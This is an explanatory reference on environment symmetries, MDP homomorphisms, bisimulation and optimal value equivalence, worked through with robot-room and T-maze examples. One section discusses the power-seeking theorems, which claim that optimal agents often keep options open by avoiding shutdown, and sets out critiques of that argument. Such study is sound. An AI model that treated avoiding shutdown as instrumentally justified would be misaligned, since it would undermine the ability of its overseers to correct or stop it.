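# Environment symmetries and MDP homomorphisms as constraints on predictions about agent behaviour

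## What is a symmetry of an environment, and what could it predict?

A symmetry of an environment is a relabelling of its situations and actions that leaves its workings unchanged. For example, if the left half of a room mirrors the right half, swapping left and right in both positions and moves is a symmetry, because each mirrored move leads to the mirrored position. Researchers use symmetries to shrink the problems that decision-making agents have to solve and to predict how agents will behave, sometimes before anyone has built them.

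The usual setting for this work is the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. An MDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state under each action, a reward function that assigns a number to what happens, and a discount rate that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action. The agent knows which state it is in. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defends the model as simple enough for proofs and general enough to cover many tasks.

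### A room with a mirror

Suppose a robot is in a room of six cells, with A, B and C along the top and D, E and F along the bottom. The robot can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Cell B has a charger, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for every time step it spends there and 0 for every step elsewhere. The discount rate, written $\gamma$, is 0.9, so a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9 and a reward two steps away by 0.81.

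A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each cell. The value of a cell under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards that the robot collects if it starts there and follows the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots\right], \quad s_0 = s.$$

A robot that starts in B and keeps pushing up against the wall stays at the charger forever and collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The best route to the charger takes one step from A, for a value of 9, and two steps from D, for a value of 8.1.

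An optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Its values, written $V^*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which splits the future into the present reward and the best continuation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

The expression inside the brackets is the Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$, which is what the robot gets if it takes action $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards. In D, moving up or right has a Q-value of 8.1, while moving left or down has a Q-value of 7.29 because the robot hits a wall and wastes a step. The table shows the room with its optimal values and moves.

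| A: 9, right | B (charger): 10, up | C: 9, left |
|---|---|---|
| **D: 8.1, up or right** | **E: 9, up** | **F: 8.1, up or left** |

### Permutations, groups and orbits

The left-right mirror swaps A with C and D with F, and keeps B and E in place. It also swaps the actions left and right, and leaves up and down unchanged. Both swaps are needed, because if only the cells were swapped, "right" would move the robot from D to E but push it into the wall at F, the mirror image of D.

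A rearrangement like this, which sends each cell to one cell and no two cells to the same one, is a permutation. Six cells have 720 permutations. A set of permutations forms a group if it contains the identity (the permutation that moves nothing), the inverse of each member, and the result of performing any two members in succession. All 720 permutations form a group, and so do the mirror and the identity alone, since mirroring twice restores the room. *Reflex* (Zhen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this two-member group to train simulated walking robots whose left and right limbs match.

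The orbit of an object is everything that the members of a group turn it into. The orbit of D under the mirror group is D and F, and the orbit of B is B alone. Reward functions have orbits too, because a permutation can move rewards from cell to cell. The mirror doesn't change the reward function that gives 1 at the charger's cell, but that function's orbit under all 720 permutations has six members, one for each cell where the reward could be. An orbit therefore depends on the choice of group, and so does much of what follows.

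A function is invariant under a transformation if transforming its input leaves its output unchanged. The optimal value is invariant under the mirror, so D and F have the same value. A function is equivariant if its output transforms along with its input. A policy that moves right from D and left from F is equivariant, since mirroring the cell mirrors the move. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the transformation does nothing to the output, as *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020) points out.

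The mirror is a symmetry of the whole MDP because it preserves both the transitions and the rewards. For every member $g$ of the group,

$$R(s,a) = R(gs, ga), \qquad P(s' \mid s,a) = P(gs' \mid gs, ga).$$

Mirroring the room top to bottom, with the actions up and down swapped, preserves the transitions but not the reward, because it moves the charger's reward from B to E. It is a symmetry of the rewardless MDP, meaning the states, actions and transitions with the reward left unspecified. Of the 720 permutations of the room's states, only four preserve the transitions under some relabelling of the actions: the identity, the left-right mirror, the top-bottom mirror and the half-turn that combines the two mirrors. Only the identity and the left-right mirror also preserve the reward.

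### Transferring behaviour

One kind of prediction uses what an agent does in one place to infer what it will do in another. If the robot goes right from A, for example, we would expect it to go left from C. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a square grid with the goal in a corner. Reflecting the grid about the diagonal through that corner, and swapping north with east and south with west, leaves the transitions unchanged. Going east from a cell on one side is then equivalent to going north from its mirror image on the other, and the two choices have the same optimal Q-value. Balancing a pole on a moving cart, a standard test problem for learning agents, also has a reflection symmetry. Van der Pol and colleagues describe how a pole falling to the right calls for the mirror image of the response to a pole falling to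 the left.

These predictions are useful because we can find a symmetry from the description of the problem, without solving it. States can have equal values without being symmetric. In the robot's room, A and E both have the value 9, but no symmetry connects them because A is a corner with two walls and E has only one. Ravindran notes that one usually has to solve an MDP to find out which of its choices have equal optimal values, so these values are usually known too late to help predict the solution.

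Even in a perfectly symmetric room, transfer can fail when optimal actions tie. From D, going up and going right are equally good, and from F, so are going up and going left. A robot that goes up from D and left from F is therefore optimal, yet its behaviour is not mirror-symmetric. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the result for "the optimal policy", as if there were only one. Zhen and colleagues more carefully state that at least one optimal policy is equivariant. The symmetry fixes the set of optimal actions at F, but not which of them a particular robot takes.

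Transfer also needs transformations that preserve the transitions. Swapping A with F while leaving the other cells alone doesn't preserve them, so it supports no prediction about behaviour in either cell. The two cells have different values, and moving right, the best move in A, wastes a step in F. Small changes to an environment can also remove a symmetry. If there is a partition between E and F, a robot in D can still go right towards the charger, but the mirrored move from F hits the partition. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, argue that real environments almost never have the full symmetry the definitions require. Obstacles, motor limits and reward design usually break it somewhere.

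### Counting goals

When nobody knows the agent's reward function, a different kind of prediction applies. It is based on how many goals favour each action in one place, rather than on what a given goal implies in two places.

A robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it enters a cupboard and stays there for ever. If it goes right, it enters a study, where it can remain or step out onto a balcony and stay there for ever. Four reward functions give 1 in a single place and 0 elsewhere. Going right is best under two of them, those that reward the study or the balcony, and going left is best under the one that rewards the cupboard. The choice makes no difference under the fourth, which rewards the starting point, because the robot leaves it for good either way. If a reward function instead assigns four different numbers to the four places, permuting them in every possible way gives an orbit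 of 24 reward functions. A very patient robot, with a discount rate close to 1, goes right under 16 of these and left under 8.

If a reward function makes left strictly better, it must give more reward in the cupboard than in the study, since the robot could otherwise have gone right and stayed in the study. Swapping the rewards of those two places makes staying in the study better than staying in the cupboard, so right becomes strictly better. The swap is reversible, so it never turns two different reward functions that favour left into the same one that favours right. Within every orbit, right is therefore strictly better for at least as many reward functions as left.

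This is a small version of the argument that Turner, Smith and colleagues make in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published in 2021). They prove that in many environments, for at least half of the decided cases in every orbit, the optimal action is one that keeps more options open. In their models that often means avoiding shutdown, which is why the theorems became the best-known symmetry argument about the behaviour of advanced AI. They count cases because one may expect a system to operate in a known environment without knowing the exact reward it will pursue.

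Counting the goals that favour a behaviour does not establish how probable that behaviour is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting gives every member of an orbit the same weight, although people may be likelier to specify some reward functions than others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the problem with an agent that values being shut down at 3, two states in a left-hand room at 2 each and two states in a right-hand room at 1 each. That agent shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s gives an agent that goes to the right-hand room, but that agent has different values. Thorstad grants that the count might bear on the agents that slightly different training would have produced. That inference needs a further premise about which goals training tends to produce, because the permutations do not provide this information.

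### Which transformations count?

Work on transfer came first. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan (1997) showed how to shrink an MDP by merging states that behave alike under each action. In *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Ravindran and Barto (2001) used maps called MDP homomorphisms to extend the method to symmetries in which matching states need different actions. The power-seeking theorems came about two decades later and used permutations for the other purpose.

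Turner and colleagues also use the phrase "environmental symmetries", but more broadly than the work on transfer does. Their usage covers permutations like swapping the cupboard and the study, which does not preserve the transitions because a balcony lies beyond the study and nothing lies beyond the cupboard. Of the 24 permutations of the four places at the fork, only the identity preserves the transitions. The swap still shows that each option on the left has a match among the options on the right.

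If only that one is allowed, each reward function is alone in its orbit. The reward function that gives reward in the cupboard favours left, and no other reward function in its orbit favours right, so the claim that right does at least as well in every orbit is false. In environments with more symmetry, some orbits stay larger, and the loss may be smaller.

Arguably, the permutations need not preserve the environment's transitions. The counting argument rearranges goals, not the environment, and permuting the values of a reward function gives another reward function that some agent could have. Mathematically, the theorem requires nothing more. The objection concerns how much weight each goal gets. When a permutation preserves the transitions, two goals that it exchanges pose the same problem under different labels, which is at least a reason to weight them equally. Sitting in the cupboard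 and sitting in the study pose different problems, so weighting those goals equally requires some other reason.

The rest of this reference therefore covers which transformations are legitimate for each prediction, and how much of the prediction remains when the illegitimate ones are excluded.

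## Which transformations respect the transition structure?

A permutation of an environment's states respects its transitions if some renaming of the actions leaves every transition probability unchanged. To write this down, let $\phi$ be a permutation of the states. For each state $s$, let $\alpha_s$ match the actions available in $s$ one-to-one with those available in $\phi(s)$. Together, they form a dynamics-preserving permutation if

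$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \alpha_s(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a)$$

for all states $s$ and $s'$ and every action $a$. Another name for this is an automorphism of the rewardless MDP. If it also satisfies $R(\phi(s), \alpha_s(a)) = R(s,a)$, it is an automorphism of the full MDP.

The matching $\alpha_s$ has a subscript because it can differ from state to state. Suppose a fault in cell F of the robot's six-cell room makes "left" move it right and "right" move it left. The room still has its left-right mirror symmetry, but no single swap of action names works in every cell. "Right" in A corresponds to "left" in C, while "right" in D corresponds to "right" in F.

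This freedom also creates symmetries that leave every cell in place. In each corner of the room, two of the four moves hit a wall and leave the robot where it is, so swapping their names there does not change the transitions. With four corners, there are $2^4 = 16$ ways to relabel actions without moving any cell. Each of the four state permutations that preserve the room's transitions can be combined with any of these 16 relabelings, which gives 64 automorphisms of the rewardless MDP. Of these, 32 also preserve the charger's reward.

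### MDP homomorphisms and quotients

Permutations never make an environment smaller. Ravindran and Barto's MDP homomorphisms can merge several states into one. A homomorphism from one MDP onto another consists of a map $f$ from states to states and, for each state $s$, a map $g_s$ from the actions available in $s$ to those available in $f(s)$. Several states or actions may have the same image, but the target MDP may not contain any state or action that is nobody's image. With bars marking the target's rewards and transitions, the maps must satisfy

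$$\bar R(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s,a),$$

$$\bar P(f(s') \mid f(s), g_s(a)) = \sum_{s'' :\, f(s'') = f(s')} P(s'' \mid s,a).$$

The sum runs over the block of $s'$, the set of states that $f$ merges with $s'$. After the merge, only the total probability of landing in the block matters. State-action pairs with the same image also have equal optimal values, which makes the smaller MDP useful for planning.

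The left-right mirror gives a homomorphism of the robot's room. We merge A with C and D with F, and in the merged cells we replace left and right with "inwards" and "outwards". Cells B and E lie on the mirror's axis, so left and right become a single action there, "sideways". The resulting smaller MDP, called the quotient MDP, has four cells and 14 cell-action pairs, down from six cells and 24 pairs.

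Any group of automorphisms of the full MDP yields a quotient in this way. The blocks are the orbits of the states, and two state-action pairs become one if some member of the group turns one into the other. Their rewards match by definition. For the transitions, take a pair $(s,a)$, a member of the group with state permutation $\phi$, and an orbit $O$:

$$\sum_{s' \in O} P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{s' \in O} P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \alpha_s(a)) = \sum_{s' \in O} P(s' \mid \phi(s), \alpha_s(a)).$$

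The left equality is the definition of a dynamics-preserving permutation, and the right equality holds because $\phi$ only permutes the members of $O$. Both pairs therefore lead into $O$ with the same probability, which the quotient can use as its transition probability. Van der Pol and colleagues call homomorphisms of this kind group-structured.

If the group preserves only the transitions, the same argument gives a smaller rewardless MDP. A reward function carries over to it only if merged pairs have equal rewards. Folding the room from top to bottom would put B, which has the charger, in the same block as E, which doesn't.

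### Bisimulation, where actions keep their names

Bisimulation is the special case of a homomorphism in which every action keeps its name. An equivalence relation on states is a bisimulation if any two equivalent states $s$ and $t$ satisfy

$$R(s,a) = R(t,a), \qquad P(C \mid s,a) = P(C \mid t,a)$$

for every action $a$ and every equivalence class $C$, where $P(C \mid s,a)$ is the total probability of landing in $C$. These are the homomorphism conditions with each $g_s$ set to the identity, as Rezaei-Shoshtari, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient*, point out. The idea is older than its use for MDPs. Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, trace it to work by the computer scientists Robin Milner and David Park around 1980 on systems without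 probabilities. Others later added probabilities and then rewards.

Keeping the action names is so restrictive that it rules out every merger in the robot's room, even of cells that the mirror exchanges. "Right" leads to the charger from A but not from C, so A and C are not bisimilar. "Up" leads from D to A and from F to C, so D and F are not bisimilar either. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives the example of walking, where advancing the free leg means moving the right leg when the left one is planted, and vice versa. An agent that merges states without translating actions can't use this regularity. Lax bisimulation, a looser relation, compares state-action pairs instead of states, and Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues report that it is exactly the relation MDP homomorphisms define.

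*Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) separates a homomorphism into two parts. The first is an adapter that translates actions, possibly differently in each state, without changing the states, and the second is a map that merges states but keeps the action names. The paper proves that an equivalence relation is a bisimulation exactly when merging the states in each of its classes gives a homomorphism with fixed action names.

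For the robot, the adapter could be a remote control with three buttons, "closer", "same distance" and "farther", that refer to distance from the charger. "Closer" sends the robot right in A, left in C and up in E. If no move has the effect a button names, the robot pushes against a wall. With these buttons as the actions, ordinary bisimulation merges cells that are equally far from the charger, giving the blocks {B}, {A, C, E} and {D, F}.

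### Mergers that no symmetry explains

The block {A, C, E} merges A with E, although no symmetry connects them. Both cells have moves that bring the robot closer to the charger, take it farther away or leave it in place, but in different numbers. A permutation would have to match these moves one-to-one, which is impossible here. A homomorphism requires only that each kind of effect available in one cell is also available in the other. The resulting quotient has three states and seven state-action pairs, half as many pairs as the quotient from the mirror.

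Random transitions can have the same effect even when every state has only one action. Suppose that, in such an MDP, state $u$ leads to a terminal state $t_1$, and state $v$ leads to $t_1$ or another terminal state $t_2$ with probability 1/2 each. The rewards are equal at $t_1$ and $t_2$, and zero at $u$ and $v$. Bisimulation merges $t_1$ with $t_2$, and then merges $u$ with $v$ because both enter the block $\{t_1, t_2\}$ with probability 1. No dynamics-preserving permutation exchanges $u$ with $v$, because $u$ has one possible successor and $v$ has two. Only the identity preserves the transitions of this MDP. A symmetry must match the probabilities of individual successors, whereas a homomorphism only has to match the total probability of entering each block.

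This extra merging depends on the reward. If the charger moves from B to A, the coarsest homomorphism of the room has the blocks {A}, {B, D}, {C, E} and {F}, so A and E are no longer merged. The room's four dynamics-preserving permutations remain valid wherever the charger is, and they can move rewards from cell to cell. A map that merges states has no inverse, so it can't move rewards this way. This matters for claims about many possible goals, because only reversible transformations generate orbits of reward functions.

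### Partition refinement

Dean and Givan's algorithm finds the coarsest bisimulation of an MDP by merging too much at first and then splitting where necessary. It works as follows:

1. Put two states in the same block if they have the same reward for every action.
2. For every state and action, add up the probabilities of moving into each block.
3. Split any block whose members have different totals.
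4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no block splits.

An MDP with eight states shows how this works. It contains $u$, $v$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ from the example above, a third terminal state $t_3$, and the states $w$, $x$ and $y$. Each state again has one action. State $w$ leads to $t_1$ or $t_3$, state $x$ leads to $u$ or $w$, and state $y$ leads to $v$ or $w$, in each case with equal probability. Only $t_1$ and $t_2$ give a reward, which is 1 per step.

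| Pass | Blocks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $\{t_1, t_2\}$, $\{t_3, u, v, w, x, y\}$ | Rewards of 1 and 0 |
| 1 | $\{t_1, t_2\}$, $\{u, v\}$, $\{w\}$, $\{t_3, x, y\}$ | The probability of entering $\{t_1, t_2\}$ is 1 from $u$ and $v$, 1/2 from $w$, and 0 from $t_3$, $x$ and $y$ |
| 2 | $\{t_1, t_2\}$, $\{u, v\}$, $\{w\}$, $\{t_3\}$, $\{x, y\}$ | $t_3$ stays in its block, while $x$ and $y$ each move to $\{u, v\}$ or $\{w\}$ with probability 1/2 |
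| 3 | No change | Members of the same block have the same totals |

The quotient has five states. States $x$ and $y$ share a block even though $x$ can lead to $u$ but not $v$, and $y$ can lead to $v$ but not $u$. The procedure ends after at most seven splits because there are only eight states. It never separates states unnecessarily, because each split separates states that differ in their rewards or in their probabilities of reaching blocks already known to be different, and every bisimulation must keep such states apart.

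To find the coarsest homomorphism instead, we ignore action names and compare only the effects available in each state. In the robot's room, the rewards give the initial blocks {B} and {A, C, D, E, F}. The first pass splits the large block into {A, C, E}, whose states have a move into {B}, and {D, F}, whose states don't. The second pass changes nothing. If we also compare action names, the first pass separates A, C and E from one another, because they reach B by different moves, and the second pass separates D from F.

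The same three blocks still define a homomorphism if a partition is placed between E and F, even though the partition breaks the left-right mirror symmetry. The robot can no longer move from F to E, but it can still get closer to the charger by going up to C. E gains a move that leaves the robot in place, but it already had one. The homomorphism therefore still correctly predicts that some move from F brings the robot to a cell one step from the charger.

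### The difficulty of finding symmetries

Partition refinement takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP, but a test for symmetry can't work with blocks alone, as partition refinement does. We can test whether two states belong in one block of a homomorphism by comparing their total probabilities of entering other blocks. Testing whether a symmetry exchanges them requires comparing the probabilities of individual successors, so we must already know where the symmetry sends each successor. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008), in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, first looked for an algorithm similar to partition refinement because they expected symmetries, as a special case of homomorphisms, to be at least as easy to find.

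"On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes" proved that finding the symmetries of an MDP is polynomially equivalent to the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether renaming the vertices of one graph can turn it into another. Reducing graph isomorphism to MDP symmetry is straightforward, because any graph can be treated as a simple MDP. The reverse reduction was less certain, because a single permutation of states can come with a factorial number of action relabellings. These relabellings don't have to be listed if the MDP is drawn as a graph with one kind of vertex for states and another for state-action pairs, since relabelling actions then permutes the state-action vertices. If the edges carry the transition probabilities and the state-action vertices carry the rewards, the symmetries of the graph are the symmetries of the MDP.

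This worst-case result need not make symmetries hard to find in practice. In *Computational Complexity of Computing Symmetries in Finite-Domain Planning*, Shleyfman and Jonsson prove the same equivalence for a related problem in automated planning, so that problem can be solved in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. They offer this as an explanation of why programs find such symmetries surprisingly easily.

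Narayanamurthy and Ravindran also tried their method with an existing program for graph isomorphism. On square grids with goals in two opposite corners, the program found all the expected reflections. The search used almost half of the time that planning in the smaller MDP saved. Even so, the method doubled the size of the largest grid they could handle in a given time.

The other test was a simplified game of soccer, in which an attacker with the ball faces a defender who moves at random. The program found that the game was not symmetric about the pitch's centre line, even though the pitch looks symmetric. When the attacker runs into the defender, the game returns to its starting position, which is lopsided. Changing the rule so that the game returns to the starting position or its mirror image with equal probability restored the symmetry. The program also found unexpected symmetries. A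 player next to the northern wall who tries to move north stays in place, so moving north and holding still are interchangeable there, like the exchangeable moves in the corners of the robot's room. People who judge an environment by how it looks can therefore see symmetries that it lacks and miss others that it has.

Some restrictions make the search for symmetries easier. If actions keep their names, every action is deterministic, and every state can be reached from one starting state, then choosing where a permutation sends the starting state determines the rest, because we can follow the same actions from both states. This leaves only as many candidates to check as there are states. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) proves a related result for games, where the search takes polynomial time under either of two restrictions on how actions are treated.

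### Learning symmetries from experience

All these methods need a complete list of the transition probabilities, but an agent that learns by trial and error has only samples of what happened, often as images. To get around this, van der Pol and colleagues have a designer specify the symmetry in advance. Other researchers try to learn it.

The usefulness of a learned symmetry depends on what is compared during training. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues learn the maps $f$ and $g_s$ together with the policy, using a distance between state-action pairs that adds the difference between their rewards to a measure of how far apart their next-state distributions are. Two pairs at distance zero have the same reward and equivalent futures, so the training is designed to enforce the conditions in the definition of a homomorphism.

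Zhang, Fang and Lan (2026), in *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes*, try to learn automorphisms directly. Their system learns several transformations, each consisting of a matrix that acts on the neural network's representation of a state and an approximate permutation of the actions. Training penalises a transformation if the Q-values in the transformed state, after relabelling the actions, differ from those in the original state. Further penalties encourage the transformations to form a group, with an identity, inverses and closure under composition. The paper reports faster learning in grid worlds and Atari games.

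Matching Q-values is weaker evidence of a symmetry than matching transitions. Every automorphism of the full MDP preserves the optimal Q-values, but so do some other transformations. In the example with $u$ and $v$, exchanging these two states while leaving the terminal states in place preserves every Q-value but not the transitions. The problem is worse early in training, when the Q-values are only estimates. If a network gave every action in every state the same value, every transformation would pass the test. The paper's guarantee is that the learned values will be nearly constant along orbits if the environment has the symmetries in question and the system can represent them. This is useful for training, but it doesn't show that a transformation found by matching Q-values preserves the environment's transitions.

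Rosas's method resembles partition refinement. The agent starts with a coarse merging of states and actions and moves to a finer one when its remaining learning error is about as small as the error that the merging causes. The merging can be probabilistic, so a state may belong partly to several blocks. Ordinary bisimulations and homomorphisms are the limiting case in which every state belongs to one block and the merging causes no error. So far, Rosas has tested the method on problems small enough to list every state in a table.

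### What other abstractions preserve

Researchers also merge states using rules that preserve less than a homomorphism does. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman ranked several merging rules, from those that preserve the whole model to those that preserve only a good choice of action. Their strictest rule, model-irrelevance, requires merged states to have the same reward for each action and the same probability of moving to each block of merged states. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri prove that this is equivalent to a homomorphism with fixed action names, so the blocks are those of a bisimulation.

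The other rules depend on the MDP's solution. $Q^*$-irrelevance merges states if each action has the same optimal Q-value in all of them, $a^*$-irrelevance merges states that share an optimal action and its value, and $\pi^*$-irrelevance merges states that share an optimal action, even if its value differs. The table compares these rules with the symmetries and homomorphisms for the robot's room.

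| Rule | What merged states have in common | Merged cells in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right mirror | Rewards and the probabilities of matching successors, after renaming actions | {A, C}, {D, F} |
| MDP homomorphism | Rewards and the probabilities of moving between blocks, after renaming actions | {A, C, E}, {D, F} |
| Model-irrelevance, or bisimulation | Rewards and the probabilities of moving between blocks, with the same action names | None |
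| $Q^*$-irrelevance | The optimal Q-value of every action | None |
| $a^*$-irrelevance | An optimal action and its value | {D, F} |
| $\pi^*$-irrelevance | An optimal action | {B, D, E, F} |

Under $\pi^*$-irrelevance, the charger's cell shares a block with three cells that have no charger, because going up is optimal in all four. Knowing the block is enough to choose an optimal action, but not to predict how much reward the robot will get or where it will be after the next step.

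Two states can also have equal values but different rewards and transitions. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri note that differences in immediate rewards and differences in what follows can cancel out. With a discount rate of 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 0.9 now and nothing afterwards has the same value as a state that gives nothing now and a reward of 1 on the next step. If the discount rate falls to 0.5, the first state's value is still 0.9, but the second's drops to 0.5. Bisimilar states have equal optimal values at every discount rate because their rewards and transitions match step by step. The same holds for states that a homomorphism merges. A prediction based on merging such states therefore still holds if we are wrong about the agent's discount rate, while a prediction based only on equal values may not.

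## What do symmetries prove about optimal policies?

Merging states with a homomorphism never changes how much reward an agent can get. Each state has the same optimal value as its image in the quotient MDP, and each state-action pair has the same optimal Q-value as its image:

$$V^*(s) = \bar V^*(f(s)), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = \bar Q^*(f(s), g_s(a)).$$

This result is called optimal value equivalence. *Geometric Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (De Santi, Arangath Joseph and colleagues, 2024) credits it to Ravindran and Barto. The result implies less about behaviour than several papers claim.

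### Why the optimal values match

The proof follows value iteration, a procedure that computes optimal values by applying the Bellman equation over and over. It starts with $V_0(s) = 0$ for every state, and each round computes

$$Q_{n+1}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_n(s'), \qquad V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a Q_{n+1}(s,a).$$

$V_n(s)$ is the largest expected discounted reward that an agent starting in $s$ can collect in $n$ steps. Each iteration multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge to $V^*$.

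Run the procedure on the original MDP and on its quotient at the same time. We can show by induction that $V_n(s) = \bar V_n(f(s))$ in every round. This is true at the start, when all values are zero. If it is true in round $n$, then $V_n$ is constant within each block of merged states, so we can add up the next-state probabilities block by block:

$$Q_{n+1}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{\bar s} \bar V_n(\bar s) \sum_{s' :\, f(s') = \bar s} P(s' \mid s,a)$$

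$$= \bar R(f(s), g_s(a)) + \gamma \sum_{\bar s} \bar P(\bar s \mid f(s), g_s(a))\, \bar V_n(\bar s) = \bar Q_{n+1}(f(s), g_s(a)).$$

The second line uses the reward and transition conditions in the definition of a homomorphism. Every action available in $f(s)$ is the image of some action available in $s$, so the best Q-value is the same in both MDPs, and $V_{n+1}(s) = \bar V_{n+1}(f(s))$. Letting $n \to \infty$ gives the theorem.

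The robot's six-cell room and its three-state quotient produce the same numbers in every round:

| Round | {B} | {A, C, E} | {D, F} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.71 | 0.81 |
| Limit | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |

Each round requires computing 24 Q-values in the room but only seven in the quotient. The values match in every round, not just in the limit, so the theorem also holds for a robot whose battery runs out after a fixed number of steps.

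*SIGMA* (2026), a paper on traffic control, uses the same induction for symmetry groups. The zero function is invariant and each round preserves invariance, so the optimal Q-values are invariant too. Zhen and colleagues give a shorter argument. $V^*$ solves the Bellman equation of a symmetric MDP, and so does $V^*$ with its states relabelled by the symmetry. The equation has only one solution, so the two are equal.

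### From the quotient back to the original

To use a policy found in the quotient, the agent has to translate it into actions of the original MDP. This is called lifting. The standard formula divides the probability of each quotient action evenly among the original actions that have it as their image:

$$\pi^{\uparrow}(a \mid s) = \frac{\bar\pi(g_s(a) \mid f(s))}{\text{number of actions } a' \text{ in } s \text{ with } g_s(a') = g_s(a)}.$$

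An optimal policy for the room's three-state quotient is to move closer to the charger and then stay there. In A, only "right" brings the robot closer, so the lifted policy goes right. In D, both "up" and "right" do, so the lifted policy chooses each with probability 1/2.

The even split is a convention, and van der Pol and colleagues note that other lifts exist. The probabilities of the merged actions only have to add up to the probability of their common image, so a robot that always goes up from D follows the same quotient policy.

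Lifting an optimal policy gives an optimal policy. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues prove something stronger for finite MDPs, which is that a lifted policy keeps its value even if it is a bad one:

$$V^{\pi^{\uparrow}}(s) = V^{\bar\pi}(f(s)) \quad \text{for every policy } \bar\pi \text{ of the quotient.}$$

We can prove this by repeating the induction with the policy's average over actions in place of the maximum. The Q-value of an action depends only on its image, so only the total probability of each set of merged actions matters, and lifting preserves those totals.

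Suppose, for example, that a faulty robot flips a coin whenever it is one step from the charger, and moves closer on heads and farther away on tails. Otherwise it behaves optimally. If $x$ is its value one step away, its value two steps away is $0.9x$, and

$$x = 0.9\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0.9x\right),$$

which gives $x \approx 7.56$. In A, this robot goes right or down with equal probability. In E, it goes up half the time and left or right a quarter of the time each. Although no symmetry connects A with E, the faulty robot does equally well from both.

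This result covers only policies that come from the quotient. A robot that goes right from A but pushes against the wall forever in C gets 9 from A and 0 from C. No policy for the quotient matches it, because the quotient merges A and C into one state. So if an imperfect agent treats merged states alike, we can infer that it does equally well in them, but the theorem gives no reason to think it will treat them alike.

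The lifting formula also requires a finite number of actions. If a robot can apply any force in a continuous range, infinitely many actions may share an image, so the formula has no number to divide by. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues avoided this problem in continuous settings by considering only deterministic policies and action maps that merge no actions. Panangaden and colleagues later removed both restrictions, using functional analysis to prove that a lifted policy still exists and keeps its value.

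### Equivariant sets of optimal actions

For an automorphism of the full MDP, with state permutation $\phi$ and action matchings $\alpha_s$, optimal value equivalence implies that $Q^*(\phi(s), \alpha_s(a)) = Q^*(s,a)$. An action is optimal if no other action in the same state has a higher Q-value. Writing $A^*(s)$ for the set of optimal actions in $s$, we therefore get

$$A^*(\phi(s)) = \alpha_s(A^*(s)).$$

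The set of optimal actions is equivariant, as the mirrored ties in D and F of the robot's room illustrate.

It follows that at least one optimal policy is equivariant. The policy that chooses uniformly at random among the optimal actions is optimal because it never takes any other action. It is equivariant because matching states have equally many optimal actions, so matching actions get the same probability. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning for Clifford Quantum Circuit Synthesis* (Yeung, Kissinger and Cornish, 2026) proves the result this way and traces it to *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications* (Zinkevich and Balch, 2001).

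Yeung and colleagues train an agent to build quantum circuits one gate at a time. Renaming the circuit's quantum bits, or qubits, is a symmetry of the task because the penalty for using a gate doesn't depend on which qubits it acts on. Suppose the only remaining work is to apply the same one-qubit gate to each of qubits 1 and 2, in either order. Swapping their names leaves the task unchanged but exchanges the two possible first moves, so an equivariant policy has to give them equal probability. An agent that always starts with qubit 1 is optimal but not equivariant.

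### A T-maze with equal rewards

A T-maze, a standard apparatus in animal experiments, has the same structure. A robot comes up the stem to a junction, where it can only turn left or right. Each arm has a middle cell and an end cell. Reaching either end gives a reward of 1 and finishes the run. With a discount rate of 0.9, the optimal value is 0.9 at each middle cell and 0.81 at the junction.

The mirror exchanges the two arms and the actions left and right, and it leaves the junction in place. An equivariant policy must therefore satisfy

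$$\pi(\text{left} \mid \text{junction}) = \pi(\text{right} \mid \text{junction}) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Turning left with any probability is optimal, including always turning left and always turning right. The mirror swaps left and right, so it maps this infinite family of optimal policies onto itself but changes every policy except the one that turns left with probability 1/2. That policy is therefore the only equivariant one in the family, and no deterministic policy is equivariant.

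If the robot could also wait at the junction, waiting there forever would be a deterministic equivariant policy, but it would earn no reward.

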